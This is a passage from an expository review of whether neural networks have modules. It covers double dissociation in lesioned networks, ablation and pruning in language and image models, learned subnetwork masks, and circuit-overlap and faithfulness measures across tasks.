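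Artificial networks make both assumptions easier to satisfy. An experimenter can damage two copies of the same network, and the remaining weights don't change unless someone retrains them. But the experimenter still has to rule out the rival explanations.

Chater also thinks that damage can be good evidence when compared with particular models. For example, Bullinaria found that damaging a single network trained to read all words could make it lose irregular words, much as KT had, and make similar mistakes. But the network could not reproduce WB's loss of non-words. WB's loss is therefore evidence against that kind of network, even without KT's.

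### One resource that looks like two modules

Another rival explanation is that both tasks depend on a single resource, but in different ways. Suppose r is the share of the resource that survives the damage, and scores on two tasks are

task 1 = 0.4 + 0.4r

task 2 = r.

| Resource left (r) | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (healthy) | 80% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 30% |

The patient with r = 0.3 does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the reverse is true of the patient with r = 0.9. Neuropsychologists call this apparent double dissociation a resource artefact, because both tasks depend on a single resource. It can be recognised because the patient with more of the resource does better than the other patient on both tasks.

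If having more of the resource never makes either score worse, the patient with more of it must do at least as well on both tasks. A single resource therefore can't explain a case in which patient A beats patient B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2. KT and WB seem to be such a case. KT was far better at non-words, and WB's 90% on real words suggests that WB was better at irregular ones. But the people with food allergies would also fit this pattern, so it rules out only a single shared resource.

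The same check applies to ablations. If ablating one group of neurons leaves a model at 52% on one task and 30% on another, and ablating a second group leaves it at 76% and 90% on the same tasks, the first group may just be more important overall. Reporting only the difference between the two scores would hide this.

### Damaging small and large networks

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater damaged small networks that had learned two tasks and considered how damage would affect larger ones. In later work, which Bullinaria's chapter reviews and extends, they concluded that a network without modules could produce only single dissociations if it was large enough to spread its work over many neurons.

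The reason is that when such a network learns to pronounce "dint", the changes to its weights also help with "tint", because both have the same short vowel. Learning "pint" makes it worse at "tint", and learning "comb" makes little difference. Over many examples, the changes for regular words add up, while those for irregular words partly cancel. The network therefore learns regular words sooner and ends up with a larger margin for error on them.

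Damage then uses up this margin. Each output neuron adds up its weighted inputs,

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

and in Bullinaria's simulations an output that should be on counts as correct if s is above 2.2. If random damage leaves a share α of the connections in a large network, the total shrinks to about αs. Suppose s is 11 for a regular word and 4.4 for an irregular one. The network loses the irregular word when half the connections are gone, but keeps the regular word until only a fifth remain. No amount of this damage would make it lose the regular word first.

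Small networks behave less smoothly. A total of 3 might consist of one contribution of 8 and several others that add up to −5, so removing a single neuron reverses the answer. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden neurons on the same task. Many single contributions were larger than the total in the network with 30, but very few were in the network with 100. In small networks, single neurons can in effect act as modules, and damage can produce dissociations in either direction. These double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires.

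An exception arises when some items are much more common than others. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that a damaged past-tense network lost regular verbs before irregular ones, apparently the opposite of Bullinaria and Chater's result. But Marchman's network was trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Frequent training also builds up a margin, and enough training can make an irregular verb more resistant to damage than a regular one. Bullinaria got the same reversal by making irregular items 20 times as frequent.

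At a ratio of around 30, the two effects nearly balanced. Light damage then removed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Bullinaria combined particular amounts of damage to neurons and to connections in a large network without modules, and obtained a double dissociation that a resource artefact could not explain. This took careful tuning, but English has a similar imbalance because rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of the language. The imbalance could therefore also affect comparisons between real patients.

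### Concrete and abstract words

David Plaut's 1995 paper seems to contradict Bullinaria and Chater, since its title begins "Double dissociation without modularity". It concerns two more patients, CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% and 67%. Each was better than the other at one kind of word, so the double dissociation isn't a resource artefact.

Plaut used a network that converted a word's letters into its meaning, and the meaning into its sounds. It represented meaning with 98 features, and concrete words had more of these features than abstract ones. "Clean-up" neurons received the meaning and fed back into it, which moved the network's rough first guess closer to the right word. Damaging the connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damaging the connections to the clean-up neurons mainly impaired the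 reading of concrete words.

According to McClelland and Lupyan, this happens because concrete words have many features that can support one another, so the feedback can repair a poor signal from the letters. Abstract words have few such features, so they depend more on a good initial signal. The network used all its parts for both kinds of word, but to different degrees, like the hand in Chater's example.

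Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about words. Plaut's two sites of damage are different parts of the network with different roles, but they aren't modules in the usual sense. Whether his model shows double dissociation without modularity therefore depends on whether one calls them modules. Bullinaria suggests that everyone would be less confused if they described their models and avoided the word "module".

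By the definition used here, neither site is a module for abstract or concrete words, because both kinds of word use both sites. Plaut's result does show that one part of the network produces a first guess and another part cleans it up. A researcher who looked only at the two kinds of word would misdescribe what these parts do.

Plaut also found that equally severe damage to the same set of connections could have very different effects, depending on which of them were removed. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, makes this variation its main objection to double dissociations. They describe apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 lesions, about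 23 will favour task 1 by more than 20 points, and about 23 will favour task 2 by more than 20. Someone who published only the most extreme case from each end would appear to have found two modules.

Neuropsychologists can't choose their patients' injuries, and the striking cases are the ones that become well known. Researchers can repeat a lesion in an artificial network hundreds of times and report the whole distribution of effects.

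### Faces, objects and computer code

Larger networks can show much clearer separation. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both did well on both, and ablation showed that it had largely separated the two tasks. Removing the filters most important for faces mainly impaired face recognition, and removing those most important for objects mainly impaired object recognition.

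The network was not designed to process faces separately, so Dobs and colleagues conjecture that the brain's face regions may also arise because separation is a good solution. The network separated other kinds of images to varying degrees. The experiment is better evidence than a pair of unusual lesions because the experimenters selected filters by their importance for one task and then measured performance on both. It still doesn't show that the two systems are separate throughout the network.

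In language models, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text. They scored each neuron by

score = (average size of its activation on code) / (average size of its activation on other text),

with a small constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until none were left.

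In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, removing enough neurons to lower accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on other text by about 20%. When removal stopped at a 5% loss on other text, the loss on code was about 35%. The neurons are clearly not interchangeable, but a 20% loss is too large to count as little effect on other tasks. Separating Python from other programming languages was even harder.

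Pochinkov had earlier summarised such results in a single figure. Plot accuracy on code against accuracy on general text as the pruning proceeds, with both starting at 1, and let A be twice the area under the curve. Then

separability = 100 × |1 − A| per cent.

Separability ranges from zero, when both abilities decline together (A = 1), to 100%, when the model loses its ability with code before its performance on other text declines at all (A = 0). In Pochinkov's larger models, separability was about 65–75% between code and general text, and about 20–35% between Python and other code.

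These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose the curve runs straight from the intact model to the point where code has lost 80% and other text 20%, then straight to the point where both have lost everything. Then A is 0.4 and separability is 60%. This doesn't mean that 60% of the model's coding ability is in a module, or that an experimenter could remove 60% of that ability without harming the model's performance on other text.

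Pochinkov and Schoots also compared MLP neurons with attention neurons. The table gives the largest gap they found between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on other text.

| Model | Dropout in training | Gap when pruning MLP neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 points | 28.4 points |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 points | 41.7 points |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 points | 41.5 points |
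| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 points | 46.6 points |

They found that abilities were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout. They had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would encourage backups. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task, but this is a guess, because only one model was trained without dropout and the models also differed in other ways.

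Removing a narrower ability can do much less damage to other abilities. In an image classifier, the same method reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 categories fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. This is consistent with a module for rockets, but also with a network that recognises rockets using parts it shares with other categories and has lost only the last step. Pochinkov and Schoots raise a similar question about code, where pruning might remove what the model knows about programming or only its ability to handle text in that format.

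### Lesions chosen for their symptoms

Several groups have tried to give language models something like aphasia. In people, Broca's aphasia involves halting, ungrammatical speech, and Wernicke's aphasia involves fluent speech that makes little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damaged models can reproduce types of aphasia like these.

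In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models with about a billion weights each and checked more than 112,000 answers for individual symptoms. Some lesions resembled one type of human aphasia more than another, but the mixture of symptoms was mostly unlike that of patients. Damage to attention and damage to the MLP blocks produced symptoms about equally often, in 57% and 59% of answers, but MLP damage led to more vague or off-topic answers, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and the forms of words. Roll and colleagues treat their lesions as a stress test and don't take the symptoms as a description of what a part normally does.

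*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows most clearly the danger of searching for a particular symptom. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They then disabled attention heads until a classifier judged the answer to be aphasic, or to show one particular type of aphasia. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. A Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion found this way in one model would look like a convincing double dissociation, even though the search had selected for those symptoms.

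But the two lesions typically shared 54% of the smaller one's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On new prompts, the damaged models still produced poor language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of impairment. The search had found sets of heads that, when damaged, led to a certain kind of answer to one question, rather than modules for grammar and meaning. Testing a lesion on tasks not used to choose it is a simple way to catch this mistake.

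### When other parts make up for the loss

Ablation can also miss a part that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when experimenters knocked out one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, a later attention layer had a larger effect and made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads across models of different families and sizes. This compensation was common in later layers but incomplete, so ablating such a head still did some harm.

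It is puzzling that models would have backups, since nobody removes their heads in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* remarks that they look like a waste of weights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require backups. In the intact model, some heads push against the answer that other heads support. If an experimenter removes the supporting heads, the opposing heads push less, so the answer suffers less than expected even though nothing has replaced the heads that were removed.

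Suppose a model's lead for the right answer is 5, and its main head contributes 5. Under one explanation, a backup head contributes nothing until the main head is removed, and then adds 3. Under the other, a counterweight head subtracts 60% of whatever the main head adds, and the rest of the model adds 3.

| Heads removed | Lead with a backup | Lead with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
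| Main head | 3 | 3 |
| Second head | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Removing the main head lowers the score by only 2 points in either model, so that experiment can't distinguish them. The models do differ when the second head is removed from an intact model, which leaves the backup model's score unchanged and raises the other's. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found seven heads that followed its predicted pattern on a test of completing sentences with the right name, and all seven were counterweights. That doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

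*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to look for dormant backup heads. It measures what each head contributes while the main heads are working, then measures again after removing them. A dormant backup contributes little in the first measurement and a great deal in the second. Removing the backups found this way along with the main heads made the model much worse at choosing the right name. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after each round of pruning for a similar reason.

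Backup circuits may work only on familiar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment that made attention heads spread their attention evenly, which stopped them from selecting anything. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on new examples of a familiar kind, but the effects were substantial on examples of an unfamiliar kind. The paper suggests that redundant circuits compensated for the loss on familiar examples but failed on unfamiliar ones. It concludes that an ablation without the expected effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

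### What replaces the missing activity

To disable one part of a transformer, an experimenter has to replace its output with another value, because the part has no natural "off" value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the main options.

| Method | What replaces the part's activity |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs |
| Resample | Its value on another input, chosen at random |
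| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input, usually with a different answer |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm to the model's performance |

Setting a unit to zero may do damage beyond removing its signal, as with the ablations of language units, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on French text and 9 on code, and later layers respond to how far it is from 10. Zero is ten times as far from 10 as either normal value, so the model may fail at both tasks, and the neuron will look like a part that both tasks share. Setting the neuron to its overall average of 10 removes only the signal. Replacing its activation with the value from another French text leaves it at 11, so the neuron will look unimportant for French.

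The size of the damage therefore depends partly on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared three ablation methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most. The researchers had expected this, because a value from an input with a different answer removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Removing a direction instead of a neuron may not remove the information, because it often survives in other directions, as Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe*.

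How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first identified the parts of a model behind a particular prediction. Removing those parts with zero, mean or resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When the researchers kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. The rate was higher with zeros partly because they also removed the parts that reduced the model's preference for the answer, so the model could end up favouring it more strongly than when intact.

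## Isolation: finding a subnetwork that does one task alone

Researchers can switch off as much of a trained network as possible while keeping its performance on one task intact, then examine what is left. If they do this for two tasks and end up with two different sets of weights, the network seems to handle the tasks separately. But a search over millions of weights can choose from so many combinations that it may find a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full network never does.

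### Learning which weights to keep

The method starts from a trained network whose weights w stay frozen. For each task, researchers look for the mask m of ones and zeros that minimises

(error of the masked network f(x; w ⊙ m) on the task) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ.

The second term adds a penalty of λ for every weight kept, so weights the task doesn't need tend to be removed. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a version for transformers called subnetwork probing.

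As with supermasks, gradient descent learns the mask through continuous numbers. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, gave each weight an adjustable number lᵢ and kept the weight with probability

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

At each step they drew random masks from these probabilities, measured the error, and adjusted the lᵢ as if the masks had varied smoothly. At the end they kept every weight whose probability was above 0.5. They used only ones and zeros in the masks because values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used a mask without randomness, σ(βsᵢ), and raised β from one round of training to the next. If sᵢ is 0.1, the mask entry is 0.52 when β is 1 and almost exactly 1 when β is 200.

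The penalty λ affects the conclusion. Setting it too low leaves unneeded weights in both masks, so the tasks appear to share them, while setting it too high removes weights the task needs. Csordás and colleagues chose λ by learning a mask for all the tasks together, raising λ until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

### Adding and multiplying in one network

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights wherever the same function is needed.

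To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. A cue specified the operation, and both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which should encourage sharing. One network was a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons, and the other was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The table gives their accuracy with different weights in place.

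| Weights in place | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Multiplication mask only | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

The two operations look perfectly separated when only one mask's weights are in place, but removing those weights usually ruins both. The exception is the addition mask in the feedforward network, though removing it still reduced multiplication to 69%. The masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks have some bias towards specialising, but neither mask is a module by the definition used here.

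The perfect scores are also easier to get than they look, because the addition mask is found using only addition problems and so doesn't need to keep the weights that process the cue. The feedforward network's addition subnetwork kept adding even when the cue was for multiplication. The LSTM's subnetworks mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were less separate than the feedforward network's.

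Overlap between the masks is harder to interpret than accuracy. Multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If overlap is the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in either mask, it could have reached only about 26% (1/3.8) even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues also divided by the size of the smaller mask and based their conclusions mainly on accuracy.

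### Two copies of one adder

The test of reuse gave a clearer result, and the networks failed it. They received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Both pairs came from the same range, so one adder could have computed both sums. The feedforward network received one pair at a time because it can't send two pairs through the same weights at once.

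Each network learned a separate adder for each pair of numbers. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights in the mask for a + b, the feedforward network got only 20% of those sums right but still got 94% of the c + d sums. The LSTM got 2% and 100%, and guessing would get 1%. The LSTM results were much the same when it received the pairs one after the other, so having to add both pairs at once doesn't explain why it learned two adders.

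These two tasks are about as alike as two tasks can be. If a network can keep separate copies of one operation, similarity between tasks is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The copies are also wasteful, because the network has to learn each one from its own examples. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. That fits the experiments by Jarvis and colleagues, in which every context had the same input items and the contexts shared a great deal.

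To reuse an adder, a network has to put both pairs of numbers into the same internal format and send each answer to the right outputs. An ordinary network has to do this routing with the same weights that transform the data, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is hard to learn. To check that their method could detect sharing, they also copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The two masks then shared nearly all their hidden weights.

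There may have been more than two copies. In another experiment, they kept all the input and output weights and deleted only the hidden weights in one pair's mask. Accuracy was still around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights were deleted. The mask contained one set of hidden weights that was enough to compute the sum, but the network had others. Some of the low overlap between the masks could therefore come from the search selecting different copies.

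Similarly, networks that learned a series of shuffled-digit tasks shared less than 20% of their weights between tasks until they began to run out of free ones. They could have reused every layer after the first, because a new first layer could have undone each shuffle.

Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to turn into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of command, then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. With the mask applied, accuracy on combinations with "jump" fell sharply. If a network had one rule for "twice", the mask would have had to keep it for the other verbs, and "jump twice" should still have worked. They conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations. I am a little more cautious, because the penalty on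 keeping weights also favors masks that produce "jump" by itself with fewer weights.

### Subroutines inside one task

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network divides a single task into steps. In one task, the network received four images of two shapes and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately, using what Lepori and colleagues call subroutines, and then combine the results. Or it could learn what the right combination looks like. Other tasks involved the number of shapes, or whether two words in a sentence agree in number, as in "the farmer is" and "the farmers are".

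They trained each network on the combined rule, froze its weights, and learned a mask for "inside" from examples in which touching didn't matter. If the network has a module for "inside", the subnetwork that the mask keeps should be better at spotting shapes that aren't inside than shapes that aren't touching. The network without those weights should be better at spotting shapes that aren't touching.

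Lepori and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, using two convolutional designs and a small version of the language model BERT. The isolated subnetworks behaved as predicted in all 16, but removing them had a statistically clear selective effect in only 8. The researchers used a separate set of examples to choose the search settings that made removal look most selective. This favours finding modules, so the eight unclear results count more against modularity than they otherwise would.

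Some networks passed for only one of the two subroutines. In a ResNet-50 trained on number and touching, removing the "touching" mask was selective and removing the "number" mask wasn't. Lepori and colleagues infer that "touching" has a small module while "number" is more spread out. But by their own counts, the "touching" masks were much larger in two of the three trained networks (about 8 million weights against 0.3–0.4 million in one of them), so removing them may have had more effect simply because it deleted more weights.

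Pretraining made the language results more consistent. Removing a subnetwork did more selective damage when BERT started from weights trained on ordinary text than when it started from random weights. Some subnetworks were also far smaller. Those for verb number in singular sentences contained 17,000–65,000 weights, compared with 1–3.4 million without pretraining. One possible reason is that training on ordinary text already rewards tracking whether each word is singular or plural. Pretraining the image networks brought no such benefit.

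### Subnetworks from a penalty on weights

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, in which a penalty on weights made networks more specialised, also isolated subnetworks, but without learning a mask. They deleted each of a network's 194,700 weights in turn and measured how much each of its five answers changed:

S = average of ‖answer with the weight − answer without it‖²

For each calculation, Shi and colleagues kept the top-scoring quarter of the weights in each layer, except those with scores of practically zero, and deleted all the others at once. With a strong penalty, so many scores were near zero that the subnetworks were much smaller than a quarter of the network, yet each did its calculation almost as well as the full network. With no penalty, or with a penalty on squared weights, the subnetworks were larger and less accurate. Each condition included 30 networks. They found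 similar selectivity with logical rules, pictures of digits and a small transformer.

The selectivity was modest, though. In another experiment, they made one calculation count five times as much in training. When that calculation was ab or a(a + b), subnetworks scored about 16–19 percentage points higher on their own calculation than on the others, relative to the full network. The gap was smaller for a² and b². Each answer was seven binary digits, scored separately, so guessing would get about half of them right, which limits how large the gap can be.

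They also connected the subnetworks in new ways. To compute a(a + b), they fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork. With the stronger penalties, this combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy without retraining. The subnetworks can evidently add and multiply numbers from elsewhere. The full network may still compute a(a + b) differently, perhaps with another copy of multiplication, as Csordás and colleagues' networks had two adders.

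Shi and colleagues chose weights by their effect on the intact network, so they could not have built a subnetwork out of weights that the full network ignores. But they used the same examples to choose the weights and to test them, and they didn't compare the results with random subnetworks of the same size or with untrained networks. They also tested each subnetwork only alone, and didn't check whether the full network could still do the other calculations without it.

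### Whether the search builds what it finds

The hand-written network T, which sorts two numbers before adding or subtracting them, shows how a mask can mislead. Because r cancels out in addition, a mask for addition can delete it. The remaining subnetwork adds x₁ and x₂ correctly without sorting them, although T always sorts them first.

Even untrained networks contain subnetworks that perform well, as *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) notes in its review of supermasks. So a working subnetwork is not, by itself, evidence of what a trained network does.

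Lepori and colleagues tested this by repeating their searches on untrained networks. They again found subnetworks better at the chosen subroutine than at the other one. But when they removed these subnetworks, accuracy on both subroutines fell to chance in the untrained ResNet-50, and the damage in the untrained BERT often followed the opposite of the predicted pattern. The isolated subnetworks differed clearly between trained and untrained networks in only 3 of 10 comparisons, while the effects of removal differed in 7. Most of the evidence for modules therefore comes from removal. This control is limited, because an untrained image network presumably can't do the task even before anything is removed. A trained network known to use one mechanism for both subroutines would be a harder test.

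As another check, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early or only the late layers. If masking had created a new way of doing the task, the masked half probably wouldn't work with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except the large feedforward network with two adders, where masking the early layers may have cut some spare pathways in half. These results are reassuring but not decisive, because T would pass the same check without r. Its last step adds whatever two numbers it receives.

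Some searches build the removal test into the objective. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses a method called DiscoGP, which rewards a mask if the subnetwork it selects reproduces the model's behaviour, if the rest of the model does badly, and if the subnetwork is small. This rules out subnetworks the model could do without. It doesn't rule out weights that every task needs, such as those that read the input, so researchers still have to check that the model can do other tasks without the subnetwork. Circuits found by other methods need the same check. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than 100 random ones of the same size, and removing them took accuracy on the task to zero or almost zero. This shows that the circuits are necessary for the task, but not that they are specific to it.

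Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter test. If the deleted weights really play no part in a task, restoring any of them, by any amount, shouldn't matter either. Their method splits a model's weights into components and estimates the importance g of each one for a given input, from 0 to 1. The share of a component that stays in place is

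g + (1 − g)u,

where an adversary picks u between 0 and 1 for every component so as to do the most damage. A component with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can be present in any amount. The mask that deletes r from T fails this kind of test. For the inputs 0.7 and 0.2, restoring only the connection that adds r to x₂ gives 1.4, where the right answer is 0.9.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a language model with 67 million weights. They think it very unlikely that learned masks would survive such partial restorations, so they doubt that the subnetworks match the model's real mechanisms. They don't report running the test on earlier masks. A mask that failed the test could still be useful evidence if removing its subnetwork harmed one task and spared another, because that result measures the full network.

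## Circuit comparisons across tasks in language models

Learning a mask for every task takes a lot of computation in a large language model with billions of weights, so researchers usually compare circuits instead. They find the parts that matter for each task by intervening on activations, then check how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. Two of the largest comparisons seem to disagree about whether language models have modules for broad abilities such as grammar and reasoning.

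### How attribution patching scores each part

Testing every neuron by activation patching would take a separate run for each, and a model with 32 billion weights can have about 1.8 million neurons in its MLP blocks. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each neuron using only one run on each of two prompts and one calculation of gradients like those used in training.

The two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning that they are nearly identical but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". Let m be the model's lead for the right answer over the wrong one. Each neuron's score is then

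attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × ∂m/∂z,

where z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt. The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which the lead changes as the neuron's activation changes.

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the lead grows by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the neuron's score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron scores close to zero if it distinguishes "keys" from "key" but hardly affects the verb, or if it strongly affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts.

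The score is only an estimate because it is calculated as if the lead changed at a constant rate. Suppose the lead equals ReLU(z − 1), and z falls from 2 to 0. The true effect is 1. The gradient is 1 at z = 2, which gives an estimate of 2, and 0 at z = 0, which gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The average here is 0.5, which gives the correct effect, 2 × 0.5 = 1.

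Researchers can score edges in the same way. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one attention head or MLP block to a later one, and a circuit can be a set of high-scoring edges.

### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The usual measure of overlap divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two tasks each have a set of 100 neurons, and 23 neurons are in both sets. Together the sets contain 100 + 100 − 23 = 177 different neurons, so the overlap is 23/177, or 13%. If the overlap were 3%, the sets would share about 6 neurons.

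To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers run the model on the original prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it has on the altered prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's lead on the original prompt, m₀ is its lead when every edge has its altered value, and m_C is its lead with only the circuit intact. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, then F = 6.8/8 = 0.85. To measure cross-task faithfulness, researchers keep the edges found for one task and run the model on prompts from another.

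Component overlap and faithfulness can disagree sharply. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) studied the completion of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. An automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's heads and MLP blocks had a faithfulness of zero. The equivalent circuit for another task had a faithfulness of 51%.

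Low cross-task faithfulness is weak evidence that two tasks use mostly different parts of a model, because one missing connection can break a series of steps. If two tasks shared every step except the last, the circuit for each could still fail completely on the other. Conversely, a few very important shared edges can give high faithfulness even if the circuits have little else in common.

### Ten tasks in models with 2–8 billion weights

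Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, applied both measures to five models. Five of their ten tasks were "formal", which tested the correct form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented noun. The other five were "functional", such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers kept just enough of the top-scoring edges to reach 85% faithfulness.

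| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped with one another hardly more than with the circuits for functional tasks. If the models had a single region for language, the formal circuits should have overlapped much more. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, though, so the circuits were not separate either. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task.

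Differences in circuit size also limit how high these overlap figures can be. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit had included all of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only about 0.24.

Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone". It runs through the whole depth of the models, so it isn't just an early stage that processes the input words. Removing this backbone from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

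The functional tasks might have overlapped with the formal ones because they were written in English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added sums written in symbols, which they tested in one model, and a task that involved repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, so English sentences can't explain most of the overlap.

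Cross-task faithfulness did separate the two groups. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks clustered together, apart from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they used whole heads and MLP blocks, or single entries of their outputs, as the units of analysis. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of task depend on different things, but much weaker evidence for a language module, because a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task.

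Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same method to test whether circuits depend on the task or on the words in the prompt. As a control, they gave five models the same arithmetic expressions with different instructions. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for calculating "two times one plus three", but not particularly similar to the one for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words.

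Kisako and colleagues also looked for shared circuits where they seemed most likely. Both sentences and sums have a nested structure, so they asked models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and which word is the head of the innermost phrase in "many students study". The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. The circuit for ordinary calculation didn't fully solve the question about "6 + 2 * 5" either. They suggest that the models may not do arithmetic by working through its structure, in which case there would be no arithmetic parser to reuse for language.

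Some of the transfer between tasks depended on circuit size. When every circuit contained the top 2.5% of edges, the circuit for spelling out expressions in Llama-3.1-8B could also do much of the arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues think this circuit included edges that spelling doesn't need. The tasks separated more clearly when each circuit was only as large as its task required.

### Forty-six tasks in models with 24–123 billion weights

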